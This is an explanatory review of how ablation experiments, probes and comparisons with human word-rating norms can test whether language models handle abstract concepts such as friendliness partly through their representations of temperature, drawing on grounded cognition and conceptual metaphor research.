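# Causal ablation as evidence for how language models represent abstract concepts

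## Abstract concepts, grounding and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Causal ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a model do. Researchers remove the contribution of one part of a trained model, leave the rest running, and measure how the output changes. Some use ablation to study how language models represent abstract concepts like justice, time or friendliness.

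In the phrase "a warm welcome", a word for temperature describes friendliness. Current models complete and paraphrase the phrase without trouble. A model might process it with some of the machinery it also uses for "warm soup", so that its handling of friendliness depends partly on its handling of heat. Or it might have learned a separate, unrelated sense of "warm" from thousands of written greetings. Either arrangement could produce the same sentences, so a model's output can't show which one it uses.

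An abstract concept here is one with no single referent that anyone can perceive. Justice and theory are examples, because people can point to a judge or a page of equations but not to justice or theory itself. A concrete concept, such as a couch, has a referent people can point to. Concreteness is the degree to which a word denotes something people can perceive.

Grounding is the connection of a concept's meaning to perception, action, emotion or social experience. As Banks and Connell (2022) explain in *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, theorists think concepts need grounding because words cannot get their meaning only from one another, as in a dictionary whose definitions lead only to further definitions. At some point, words have to connect with experience of what they refer to. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether anything inside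 a model trained only on text could count as grounding.

### Grounded cognition and conceptual metaphor

Grounded cognition is a family of theories in which thinking reuses the systems for perceiving and acting. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, bases his version on the distinction between modal and amodal symbols. A modal symbol is in the same system as the perception it came from. For example, the neural systems that represent colour when a person looks at a lemon also represent, to a significant extent, its colour when the person only thinks about one. An amodal symbol belongs to a separate code and resembles its object no more than the word "chair" resembles a chair. On the modal account, attention picks out one component of an experience, such as a cat's purr, and memory stores it. Memories of the same component build up into a "simulator", which can partly re-create the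 purr when no cat is present.

Abstract concepts are hard for this theory to explain because something like truth has no look or sound to re-create. Barsalou proposes that people simulate whole episodes, including what happens in their own minds. For example, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, imagines the scene, looks outside, and finds that the imagined scene matches the real one. "True" refers to that match. The concept therefore needs a sequence of events as its background, attention to single out the match, and memories of inner states such as imagining and comparing. Barsalou concedes that people may not represent truth this way. His own evidence was preliminary and came from a pilot study in which people listed more events and inner states for words like "truth" and "magic" than for "car" and "watermelon".

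Conceptual metaphor theory offers another account of how abstract concepts draw on experience. A conceptual metaphor is a systematic mapping from a familiar source domain to an abstract target domain. Lakoff and Johnson (2003) begin *Metaphors We Live By* with the example of argument as war, in which people attack positions, defend claims and lose ground. Lakoff (1993) holds that the mapping is in thought and that the figures of speech result from it. The Metaphor Home page lists "They gave me a warm welcome" under *Affection Is Warmth*, with warmth as the source domain and affection as the target. It lists "the cold shoulder" and "a real cold fish" under the companion metaphor that dislike is cold. The mapping is systematic because both ends of the temperature scale carry over, which a stock phrase would not require.

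The 2003 afterword to *Metaphors We Live By* traces the metaphor "affection is warmth" to infancy. When a parent holds a child affectionately, the child feels warmth and affection together, and connections form between the brain regions that deal with temperature and with emotion. Other metaphors come from other experiences, as "more is up" comes from watching the level rise when someone adds to a pile.

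No single metaphorical mapping supplies a whole concept. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, show this with ideas, which English speakers treat as plants (a budding theory), food (something to digest) and money (two cents' worth). These metaphors are inconsistent in places, and each covers only some aspects of what an idea is. An experiment on one mapping therefore tests only some aspects of a concept, and a negative result does not count against the others.

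Some of what passes from source to target is very sparse. Johnson (1989), in *Image-Schematic Bases of Meaning*, calls these recurring patterns image schemas. One example is centre and periphery. Whatever a person looks at is at the centre of the visual field, and the surroundings fade towards the edge. People use the same pattern when they speak of the central tenets of a theory or of fringe opinions. In Johnson's mapping, the visual field corresponds to the domain of knowledge, an object in view to an idea, visual focus to attention, and a visually important object to an important idea. His other schemas include containers, paths, balance and up-down. Gibbs and Colston (1995) add that image schemas derive from perceptual and motor processes but are not themselves sensorimotor. Finding that a model uses an up-down ordering for quantity would therefore be evidence of spatial structure, but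 not yet of anything like seeing.

Barsalou objects that metaphor alone cannot explain abstract concepts. Someone who knew only that anger is like hot liquid bursting from a container would hardly know what anger is. Nor could anyone map a source domain onto a target that has no content of its own. He adds that metaphorical language may mislead theorists. In "John exploded in anger", "exploded" may have a second sense, the sudden onset of angry behaviour, which a listener retrieves directly without thinking of containers. He thinks novel metaphors probably do require the mapping, while familiar ones can bypass it. "A warm welcome" is a very familiar metaphor, so models as well as people may treat this use of "warm" as a separate sense.

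*Metaphor* (Jamrozik, McQuire and colleagues, 2016) describes an intermediate view. An abstract concept starts as a placeholder with little content, and people fill it in by comparing it with several concrete domains. With repeated use, the concept keeps what the comparisons have in common, mostly relations, and loses much of the sensory detail. On this account, a concept could develop through metaphor and still retain rather little sensory content.

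### What people were asked to rate

Experiments on models need an outside measure of how sensory or abstract a word is, usually taken from norms, which are large tables of human ratings. The standard source for concreteness is *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman. They recruited American raters online in 2013 and asked how concrete the meaning of each word was, from 1 (abstract, language based) to 5 (concrete, experience based). The instructions described a concrete word, such as "couch", as easiest to explain by pointing or demonstrating, and an abstract word, such as "justice", as easiest to explain with other words. The final list covers 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions, all of which at least 85 per cent of raters knew.

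Brysbaert and colleagues asked people rating the concreteness of words to consider all the senses and their own actions, but the raters mostly did not. "Deafening" received a concreteness score of 1.41, close to the bottom of the scale, although people gave it the maximum score for hearing in another set of norms. Brysbaert and colleagues found that concreteness scores correlated positively with ratings for sight and touch, and slightly negatively with ratings for hearing. A model component that tracks concreteness scores may therefore track visibility and tangibility more than perceptibility in general.

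*Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* (Pollock, 2017) showed that for nearly every word with an average in the middle of the scale, the mean does not reflect the judgements that raters actually made. A mean of 3 can come from raters who split between 1 and 5, perhaps because they had different senses of the word in mind. Raters also saw words in lists rather than in sentences, so "warm" has a single score whether it describes soup or a welcome.

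Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019), in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, separated the senses that concreteness runs together. About 3,500 people rated 39,707 concepts for how strongly they experience each one through touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception (sensation from inside the body), and through action with the mouth, hand and arm, foot and leg, head, and torso. Each of the 11 scales runs from 0, not experienced at all, to 5, experienced greatly. To sum up a word in one number, researchers often use the Minkowski-3 distance:

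S = (r₁³ + r₂³ + … + r₁₁³)^(1/3)

Here r₁ to r₁₁ are the 11 ratings, and the maximum score is 11.12. Cubing makes the strong ratings dominate. For example, a word rated 4 for vision, 2 for touch and 0 elsewhere scores about 4.16, only slightly more than the 4 it would score for vision alone.

On this measure, Banks and Connell found an average of 4.79 for 784 members of abstract categories and 5.23 for 1,298 members of concrete ones, a gap of about 4 per cent of the scale. Concrete items were associated more with touch and with hand and arm action, while abstract items were associated more with hearing and interoception. The gap is narrow partly because of how they sorted the categories. They counted "racket sport" as abstract, for example, although people can watch tennis. But positive emotions also scored about as high as tools and furniture, so a study cannot assume that an abstract word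 has no sensory associations.

Experiments on models also use two other sets of word ratings. The Glasgow Norms, which Scott and colleagues published in 2019, cover 5,553 English words. Raters judged emotional valence, arousal and dominance on nine-point scales, and concreteness, imageability, familiarity, age of acquisition, size and gender association on seven-point scales. Troche, Crutch and Reilly collected ratings of 750 words on 14 dimensions, also using seven-point scales. The dimensions include colour, touch, sound, emotion, morality, social interaction, thought, time, space and quantity, so they describe abstract words in more detail than a low concreteness score does.

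### How text can carry sensory structure

A language model that has never felt heat can still learn a good deal about it from text, because people write about the world they perceive. They write that soup steams, that it burns the tongue, and that one should let it cool. They use "tepid" for things they expected to be hot, and "lukewarm" in similar contexts. To predict such sentences well, a model needs internal states that separate hot things from cold ones, and it may come to represent "tepid" as somewhere between "cool" and "hot". Text also has gaps, because writers tend to leave out what every reader can see, such as the fact that bananas are yellow.

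Writers also use these metaphors in text, calling smiles and receptions warm and stares and refusals cold, and a model can learn to associate heat with affection from these pairings. The explanation for humans is that children experience warmth and affection together, as when a parent holds them. This does not apply to a model, but a model could still link the two domains. The link could be as shallow as a list of set phrases or as deep as a single internal scale for both.

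A language model trained only on text doesn't fit neatly into Barsalou's division between modal and amodal representations. It has no perceptual system, so nothing in it is modal in his sense. He also describes the internal states of many neural networks as arbitrary, because training starts from random values and different starting values would produce different states. But he holds that amodal symbols for blue and green need be no more alike than those for blue and red, and in a model trained on human writing, the similarities between representations of colour words may well follow the similarities between colours. Experiments on a text-only model can therefore test a modest claim, that the model handles language about friendliness with parts it also uses for language about temperature.

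### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in large models. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a typical layer does the following to the vector x:

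y = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x′ = y + MLP(y)

Every layer adds to the same total, so researchers can subtract a single contribution and run the later layers on the rest. The intermediate numbers that the model computes for a given input are its activations.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head brings in a weighted mixture of information from the tokens so far. At "welcome" in "a warm welcome", a head may put most of its weight on "warm". In most current models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the activations at "warm" cannot depend on whether "welcome" or "soup" comes next. An experimenter who needs activations that reflect both words must measure them at "welcome", or rewrite the phrase as "the welcome was warm" and measure them at "warm".

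The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it consists of neurons that each compute one number from the input y, a = f(w·y + b), where w is a learned list of weights, b is a learned constant and f is a function that typically keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones. Each neuron then adds a times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron active on "warm" may also be active on something unrelated to heat or kindness.

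For that reason, researchers often look for directions instead. A direction is a line in the space of possible activations. If u is a vector of length one along that line, the dot product u·x gives the position of activation x on it. Temperature might vary along one line, from "icy" at one end to "scorching" at the other. A property that varies along several independent lines occupies a subspace.

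One common way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a property from activations. To find concreteness, a researcher might collect activations for several thousand words and fit weights so that w·x + b comes as close as possible to the human ratings, then check the fit on words held out from the training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any ratings. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small selection out of many units:

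x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The dᵢ are learned directions, c is a constant vector, and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero on any given input. The rarely active units are called SAE features. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "warmth" is an interpretation and can be wrong.

### Present, used, and of what content

If a probe can read temperature from a model's activations at the end of "the welcome was warm", the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a reader can sometimes tell from a letter's handwriting which hand held the pen, though this has no bearing on what the letter means.

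Whether the model uses the information is a separate question, and here ablation comes in. If a researcher removes the temperature direction and the model no longer judges the welcome to be friendly, while its other abilities hold up, then what was removed probably contributed to the judgement. (How to do the removing, and what can go wrong, take some care.)

Even so, the result would not establish that the model understands friendliness through heat. The direction that a probe found using temperature words might also encode the identity of the word "warm", or a general pleasantness that soup and welcomes share. Either could affect the judgement without being sensory or metaphorical. To separate heat, pleasantness and the word itself, a researcher needs cases where they don't all occur together, such as a fever, which is warm but unpleasant, or a host described as kind and attentive in a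 sentence with no word for heat.

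## What rival accounts predict when a component is removed

A model might misjudge friendliness after a researcher removes its temperature direction. This result helps explain how the model represents friendliness only if some accounts of the model predict it and others do not. Research on people offers at least five accounts of how abstract concepts might work, and each suggests something a language model could have learned.

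### Five accounts

The most literal account is that the model reuses sensory structure. It would judge a host's friendliness partly with activations it also uses for the heat of a bath, much as people re-create parts of past perceptions in Barsalou's theory. In a text-only model, "sensory structure" means what the model has learned about heat from text, such as which things are hotter than others and what hot things do to skin.

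The best argument that people reuse sensory and motor representations for abstract thought comes from evolution. In *Space for thinking*, Casasanto (2010) asks how natural selection could have equipped foragers to invent calculus, which they had no use for. He suggests that the mind recycles these older representations, just as feathers regulated small dinosaurs' body temperature before any animal used them to fly. Like evolution, training makes small changes to what already exists, so a model that has learned a scale for heat might extend it to friendliness.

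A metaphorical mapping would carry over less from the source domain. *Metaphoric structuring* (Boroditsky, 2000) proposes that people import the source domain's relations but not its surface features. For example, people who speak of ideas as food understand that a good idea can satisfy an intellectual appetite, but they don't expect ideas to be tastier when fried. A model might likewise reuse the order from cold through lukewarm to hot to rank hosts from hostile to affectionate.

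Boroditsky supports a mapping by pointing out that it runs in one direction, since English speakers often describe ideas in terms of food and rarely the reverse. The psychologist Gregory Murphy, who doubts that people think in metaphors, suggested that such asymmetries may arise just because people want to talk about love more than about journeys. Boroditsky replies that American households surely talk about meatloaf more than about mental representation.

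She also distinguishes a strong version of the account from a weak one. In the strong version, people carry out the mapping every time they think about the target. In the weak version, they have used the mapping so often that they have stored the result in the target domain and no longer need the source. If a model has stored the result, its scale for friendliness could have the shape of a temperature scale and still work after the temperature scale is removed.

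Sensory reuse and mapping are hard to tell apart, even in people. *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought* reports that people who took a flight or waited in a lunch line changed how they thought about time. The results suggested that the change came from thinking about the spatial experience rather than from the experience itself, which favours a mapping. In a language model, sensory reuse would carry over details, such as heat burning and soup cooling, while a mapping would carry over the ordering. A single direction contains little more than an ordering, so removing it will not show which account is right.

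Temperature and friendliness might also both depend on a third dimension, such as valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. A hot bath and a kind host are both pleasant, so one scale could represent both. Some psychologists think that emotion supplies much of the meaning of abstract concepts. Winter (2023), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, checked this against word ratings from ten languages. In all but Mandarin and Cantonese, strongly positive and strongly negative words tended to be less concrete. But the idea fitted only a small subset of abstract concepts, and the result reversed when Winter measured abstractness without concreteness ratings. Valence may still link temperature to friendliness, but it is unlikely to explain abstract concepts in general.

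The other candidate is magnitude. Walsh's theory of magnitude (ATOM) holds that the brain represents space, time, number and brightness with one common system for "more" and "less". Its best support comes from brain imaging. *Gradient Organization of Space, Time, and Numbers in the Brain* reviews studies in which space, time and number activated overlapping regions. Casasanto and Pitt (2019), in *Faulty magnitude detector*, object that people also associate numbers with positions from left to right, though neither side is a greater quantity. A language model with a general scale for degree could use it to represent both how hot soup is and how friendly a host is.

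Word association is a simpler explanation. A model could complete and paraphrase "a warm welcome" just by learning which words go together. Paivio's dual coding theory is the precedent in psychology. It holds that people represent concrete concepts in both words and images but rely more on words for abstract ones. Winter describes a large body of evidence that language matters most for abstract concepts, including brain-imaging studies in which abstract concepts activated language networks more than concrete ones did. The argument is stronger for language models, since they learn by predicting words.

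The model may also have separate senses of "warm", one for heat and one for kindness. Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor*, argue that people understand a new metaphor by comparing two things, and switch to categorizing once the metaphor becomes conventional. Someone who hears "my job is a jail" can then place the job in the category of unpleasant, confining situations without thinking about prison buildings. *Metaphor Comprehension* calls a word like "jail" polysemous, because it has one meaning tied to its original domain and a related one that applies more widely. The best argument for separate senses is that retrieving a stored meaning takes less work than repeating a comparison.

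In a fully trained model, a separate sense would look much like a stored mapping. The two differ in how they formed, because only a stored mapping requires the model to have built its scale for friendliness out of its scale for temperature. To tell which one a model has, a researcher would need copies of the model saved earlier in training.

### One removal and four tasks

To test these accounts, a researcher could find a direction for literal temperature by training a probe on sentences about hot and cold things. The sentences should include fevers and cold drinks in July, so that the probe cannot succeed by tracking pleasantness. The researcher then removes the direction by moving every activation to the same position along it, so that hot and cold no longer differ there. The model answers four sets of questions before and after the removal:

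- Literal temperature: Is fresh soup hotter than ice cream?
- Conventional metaphor: Ana gave him a warm welcome. Was she friendly?
- Plain friendliness: Ana asked after his family and carried his bags. Was she friendly?
- Fairness: The judge listened to only one side. Was the hearing fair?

Fairness is the unrelated abstract task because it involves neither heat nor friendliness. The table shows the change in the model's accuracy that each account predicts.

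| Account | Literal temperature | Conventional metaphor | Plain friendliness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory reuse | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Metaphorical mapping, repeated each time | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Metaphorical mapping, stored in the target | Falls | Little or no change | No change | No change |
| Shared dimension (valence) | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
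| Word association | Falls | Falls | Little or no change | No change |
| Separate senses | Falls | No change, unless the direction also encodes the word "warm" | No change | No change |

Every account predicts that the model will get worse at judging literal temperature, so this task checks the method. If the model ranks soup as hotter than ice cream as reliably as before, the removal has failed and the other results mean little. In her experiments on people, Boroditsky similarly confirmed that her spatial questions affected other spatial judgements before testing whether thinking about space affects thinking about time.

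Results on conventional metaphors cannot show which account is correct. Suppose removing the direction lowers the model's accuracy on "a warm welcome" from 95 to 70 per cent. The model may have lost a mapping from heat to affection, or it may have lost part of its ability to recognise the word "warm". The word-association account predicts this fall, and so does the separate-senses account if the direction carries information about the word itself. If accuracy stays the same, the model could have either a separate sense of "warm" or a stored mapping.

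New metaphors do not solve the problem. A model is unlikely to have a stored sense for "his reply was barely room temperature", so it may well have to work out the meaning from literal temperature. But it would need to do that whether or not it normally represents friendliness in terms of heat.

The plain friendliness task is decisive because its sentences contain no temperature words for the model to misread. If ablating the temperature direction makes the model worse at judging whether Ana was friendly, that judgement probably depended on something along that direction. Neither the separate-senses account nor the stored-mapping account predicts this result.

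Word association could still produce a small fall through intermediate words. "Hugged" and "fireside" often appear near "warm", for example, so the researcher should avoid them. The researcher can also count how often the words in each question appear near temperature words in a large collection of text. If association explains the fall, the questions with the highest counts should show the largest fall.

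The fairness questions then help to rule out valence. Fair hearings are pleasant and unfair ones unpleasant, so a model that has lost its scale for pleasantness should do worse on them too. To take an invented case, suppose the model answers 90 per cent of both the friendliness and the fairness questions correctly before the removal, and 75 and 88 per cent afterwards. The loss specific to friendliness is:

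(90 − 75) − (90 − 88) = 13 percentage points

If accuracy on fairness had instead fallen to 76 per cent, the specific loss would be only 1 point. Shared valence or general damage to the model would then explain the result better than metaphor. A neutral abstract task, such as deciding whether one category includes another, could help separate valence from damage. The researcher could test for a shared scale of magnitude by asking the model which of two numbers is larger.

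The predictions in the table apply only if the researcher removed the shared dimension, valence, along with temperature. If the examples of fevers and cold drinks successfully separated temperature from valence, the temperature direction contains little valence, and removing it should leave both friendliness and fairness intact. The researcher would then also need to remove a direction for pleasantness before concluding anything about valence.

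### Asymmetry between source and target

If people understand a target domain through a source domain, the source should affect the target more than the target affects the source. Psychologists have tested this prediction mainly with space as the source and time as the target.

Boroditsky asked students which day a Wednesday meeting would fall on if it moved "forward" two days. People who think of themselves as moving through time tend to answer Friday, while people who think of time as moving towards them tend to answer Monday. Some students first answered questions about pictures in which an observer moved past objects, and 73.3 per cent of them chose Friday. Others first saw pictures in which the objects moved, and 30.8 per cent of them chose Friday.

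A second experiment also tested whether thinking about time influences thinking about space. When students answered spatial questions first, 63.9 per cent gave a matching answer about time. When they answered questions about time first, only 47.2 per cent gave a matching answer about space, which is close to chance. Boroditsky concluded in favour of the weak version of metaphorical mapping. If people always needed spatial thinking to think about time, the questions about time should have brought it to mind and influenced the next spatial answer.

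She also considered whether a shared dimension could explain this result. Space and time might both depend on a general way of ordering things, with space more closely connected to it. In that case, spatial questions should prepare people for questions about time better than other questions about time do. In a third experiment, she measured how much faster people answered questions about time when the earlier questions used the same scheme. The benefit was 129 milliseconds after spatial questions and 130 after questions about time, so spatial questions had no advantage.

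These experiments relied on language, and people may link space and time only when using words. So Casasanto and Boroditsky (2008), in *Time in the mind*, used lines on a screen. In the first of six experiments, English speakers watched 162 lines grow from left to right and used mouse clicks to reproduce either the length or the duration of each. Length and duration varied independently. People judged longer lines to have lasted longer, but duration did not affect their judgements of length. The asymmetry remained when they knew in advance which property to judge, when a tone marked the duration, and when the lines stood still. Casasanto stresses that an asymmetry need not be complete, since people also use time to describe distance, as when they say that two brothers live five minutes apart.

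The same pattern appears in children. In *Space and time in the child's mind*, Bottini and Casasanto (2013) showed animated snail races to 56 Dutch and Brazilian children aged 4 to 10. Distance interfered with the children's judgements of duration much more than duration interfered with their judgements of distance. Bottini and Casasanto argue that ATOM gives no reason to expect this, because a common system for magnitude should let each quantity affect the other.

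Later experiments suggest that the asymmetry depends on the task. Bratzke and Ulrich (2025), in *Space–time interference between the length and duration of static lines*, report that a preregistered replication of the first line experiment did not find a consistent asymmetry. They also point out that when two lines grow for the same amount of time, the one that ends up longer grows faster, so people may use speed to judge duration.

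In their own experiments, which used static lines and a rating scale, length and duration affected each other. When people learned only afterwards which property to judge, length affected duration about twice as much as duration affected length (regression slopes of 0.048 and 0.022). When they knew beforehand, the slopes were 0.019 and 0.023, which did not reliably differ. Cai and Connell (2012), in *Space-Time Interdependence and Sensory Modalities*, found the opposite asymmetry. People touched unseen sticks while listening to a note, and the note's duration affected how long the stick seemed, but not the other way round. People judge length less precisely by touch than by sight, so the direction of influence may depend partly on which property is harder to perceive.

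The corresponding test in a language model is to find a direction for friendliness, using sentences without temperature words, and remove it instead of the temperature direction. If the model repeats a mapping from temperature to friendliness each time, removing temperature should harm friendliness more than removing friendliness harms temperature. If the two concepts share a dimension, each removal should harm the other concept by a similar amount.

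The comparison has to allow for how well each removal worked. One way is to divide the loss in the other domain by the loss in the domain that the researcher targeted:

r = loss in the other domain / loss in the targeted domain

Suppose removing the temperature component lowers the model's score by 40 points on literal temperature and 12 on plain friendliness, so r = 12/40 = 0.3. Removing the friendliness component lowers the score by 20 points on friendliness and 6 on temperature, so r is again 0.3. The losses of 12 and 6 points differ only because the second removal was half as effective.

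A real asymmetry would count against a shared dimension, but it would not rule out word association. English speakers use spatial words for time far more often than temporal words for space, and a model could learn this imbalance from text alone. Casasanto and Boroditsky avoided this problem in people by testing them with lines instead of sentences. A text-only model cannot take a test without language, so the best substitute is to keep temperature words out of the friendliness questions.

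### Double dissociation

Suppose removing the temperature direction makes the model worse at judging literal temperature but not friendliness. This single dissociation suggests that the two judgements rely on different parts of the model, but the friendliness questions may just be easier. If a question says that Ana asked after a guest's family and carried his bags, the model can miss one clue and still answer correctly.

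A double dissociation answers the objection that the friendliness questions are merely easier. Removing one direction harms performance on the temperature questions but not on the friendliness questions, and removing another does the opposite. If the difference were only due to difficulty, performance on the friendliness questions should have dropped less both times.

Psychologists use the same reasoning about people. *Dissociations and interactions between time, numerosity and space processing* notes that if a single mechanism handled both time and number, an impairment to it should affect both equally, and nobody should lose one while keeping the other. Similarly, a double dissociation in a language model would count against a single scale that handles both temperature and friendliness. It would also count against a mapping from temperature to friendliness that the model repeats each time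 it judges friendliness, because those judgements would then fail without temperature. Such a mapping predicts that removing temperature harms both kinds of judgement, while removing what is specific to friendliness harms only judgements of friendliness. Word association, separate senses and a stored mapping are all compatible with a double dissociation.

Double dissociations may be fairly easy to produce in a model, because researchers choose which directions to remove. A probe trained on temperature and another trained on friendliness can each pick up what is distinctive about its own domain, and both can miss a direction the two judgements share. A double dissociation shows that each judgement depends on something the other does not, but the two may still have a good deal in common. To find what they share, researchers can search for a direction whose removal harms judgements of both temperature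 and friendliness but leaves judgements of fairness intact.

Several accounts may also be true of the same model. *Of magnitudes and metaphors* argues that ATOM and conceptual metaphor theory are complementary because ATOM better explains simple associations that appear early in life, while metaphor theory better explains richer ones. A model might similarly use one general scale for both how hot and how friendly something is, and separate features for what heat and friendliness each involve. Removing the scale would then harm both judgements, while removing either set of features would harm only the corresponding judgement.

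## Evidence from ratings, probes and training with images

Removing a temperature direction requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind many of the strongest models don't give outsiders. Much of the evidence on abstract concepts therefore comes from easier methods. Researchers compare a model's answers with people's, read information from activations without altering them, or compare models trained with and without images.

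### What a model can learn about the senses from text

A model can reuse sensory structure for abstract concepts only if it has already learned some of that structure. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence that models can learn it from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, they found that models trained on text recover some of the structure of human colour perception. They considered a complete match unlikely, because people's use of colour words depends on much besides what they see.

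Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, extended the question to about 4,442 words. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate the words on 18 dimensions from the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. Seven were non-sensorimotor (such as valence, arousal and concreteness), six were sensory and five were motor. When asked about the senses or movement, ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each concept, which makes the ratings predictions about people.

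Xu and colleagues compared how well models' ratings matched those of individual people with how well people's ratings matched each other. Models did not do significantly worse than people in 16 of 28 cases in the non-sensorimotor domain, 4 of 24 in the sensory domain and 2 of 20 in the motor domain. GPT-4 accounted for all the sensory and motor cases.

They also compared how people and models arrange words by similarity. For example, "pasta" and "roses" both have strong smells, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. The OpenAI models' arrangements matched the human one less closely in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, and much less closely in the motor domain. The Google models' arrangements matched much less closely in both the sensory and motor domains, with no reliable difference between the two. Controlling for the words' concreteness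 barely changed the pattern of ratings, so the models' difficulty was with sensory and motor knowledge rather than with concrete words.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones rate sensory content much better. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on the 14 dimensions that Troche, Crutch and Reilly used. For each dimension they calculated Pearson's r, which is 1 if a model's ratings rise exactly in line with people's and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling, the agreement expected between two panels of people, at about 0.89 in their main text but 0.78 in an appendix, so it is unclear how far the model falls short of it.

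Larger models did much better on the sensory dimensions. In the Gemma 3 family, the average sensory correlation rose from −0.09 at 4 billion parameters (learned numbers) to 0.70 at 27 billion. Llama 3.1 rose from −0.16 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion, although its developers trained it only on text. Self-motion remained hard at every size. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the sensory dimensions but only 0.12 on self-motion.

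### What comes up when nobody asks

A model that can rate how strongly "justice" relates to emotion may not draw on emotion when it processes the word. To see what models produce without being asked for ratings, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated an experiment published in 2018 by Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer. Participants read an abstract noun and list whatever properties, situations or associations come to mind. For "sympathy", the instructions give the example "hug, friends, joy, sun". A hug counts as sensorimotor, friends as social, joy as an internal state, and the sun as a verbal association.

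Each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, and repeated the task ten times. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the properties into the four categories. For each category, the researchers then calculated r between the share of properties that the model and the human participants gave to each noun, and averaged the results:

mean r = (r_sensorimotor + r_internal + r_social + r_verbal) / 4

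A model scores well only if it gives sensory properties to the same words as people do. A similar overall share of sensory properties is not enough.

Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at about 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, did almost as well, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models listed more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. They listed roughly as many sensory properties as people, but often for different words. Their lists were also more similar to one another than to people's.

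The human participants had responded to German nouns and the models to English translations, which might explain part of the gap. But a second experiment, using English materials from Kelly and colleagues, gave a similar result. On 236 abstract words, the best model reached 0.33 in the main text and 0.36 in the full results, against a ceiling of 0.91. The sorting also seems sound, because although Gemini's labels matched a human expert's only 67 per cent of the time, relabelling three models' answers by hand changed their mean r by only about 0.014.

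Models seem to list properties differently from people in general, and the difference is larger for abstract words. In the results of Chlapanis and colleagues, models scored between 0.29 and 0.53 even on concrete words, where the human ceiling was above 0.9. These results don't support the paper's stronger claim that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts.

Word association fits these lists best of the rival accounts. Chlapanis and colleagues likewise attribute the surplus of verbal associations to training on predicting words. But the properties a model lists are a poor guide to how it makes other judgements. A model could use its temperature scale to judge a host's friendliness and still list "guest, smile, greeting, kindness" for "hospitality". People who tested only its lists would conclude that it relies on word association.

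### Matching ideas to objects by size

A test of metaphor comes closer to the mapping account. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines semantic size, or how big a thing or idea seems. In the Glasgow Norms, people rate "love" as large and "hush" as small. Yao and colleagues asked 74 people and a range of models which of three objects makes the best metaphor for an idea, as in "To roar is like a(n)...". In half of the 512 questions, one object was large, one medium and one small, so someone who ignored size would choose the object that matched the idea in size about 33 per cent of the time.

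| | Large object chosen for a large idea (%) | Small object chosen for a small idea (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (text only) | 32.7 | 35.5 |
| MiniCPM, built on Llama 3 8B (text and images) | 49.2 | 45.5 |
| Vicuna 7B (text only) | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA, built on Vicuna 7B (text and images) | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B (text only) | 45.2 | 39.8 |
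| LLaVA, built on Mistral 7B (text and images) | 44.9 | 33.3 |

People and several models tended to match ideas with objects of similar size. To rule out simpler explanations, Yao and colleagues matched the words for length and frequency, and excluded objects whose vectors in another language model were too similar to the idea's vector. This makes it unlikely that a model picked an object just because its name often appears near the idea's name.

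An indirect association could produce the same choices. Writers describe both love and galaxies as vast, so a model could connect them through "vast" without mapping physical size onto anything. A general scale of magnitude would also predict this result. The test shows that some models share a human tendency in choosing metaphors, but it can't distinguish such a mapping from either alternative.

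Yao and colleagues conclude that training with images makes models more human-like. The results for the models built on Llama 3 and Vicuna support this conclusion, but GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, matched ideas to objects at least as consistently as people did. The Mistral model got worse at matching small ideas after image training. Images may help some models learn about size, but models don't need them to learn it.

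### Training with and without images

Xu and colleagues also looked for an effect of training with images by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. They used the human ratings to measure how closely each dimension is related to vision. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions closest to vision, such as imageability. This closeness accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini.

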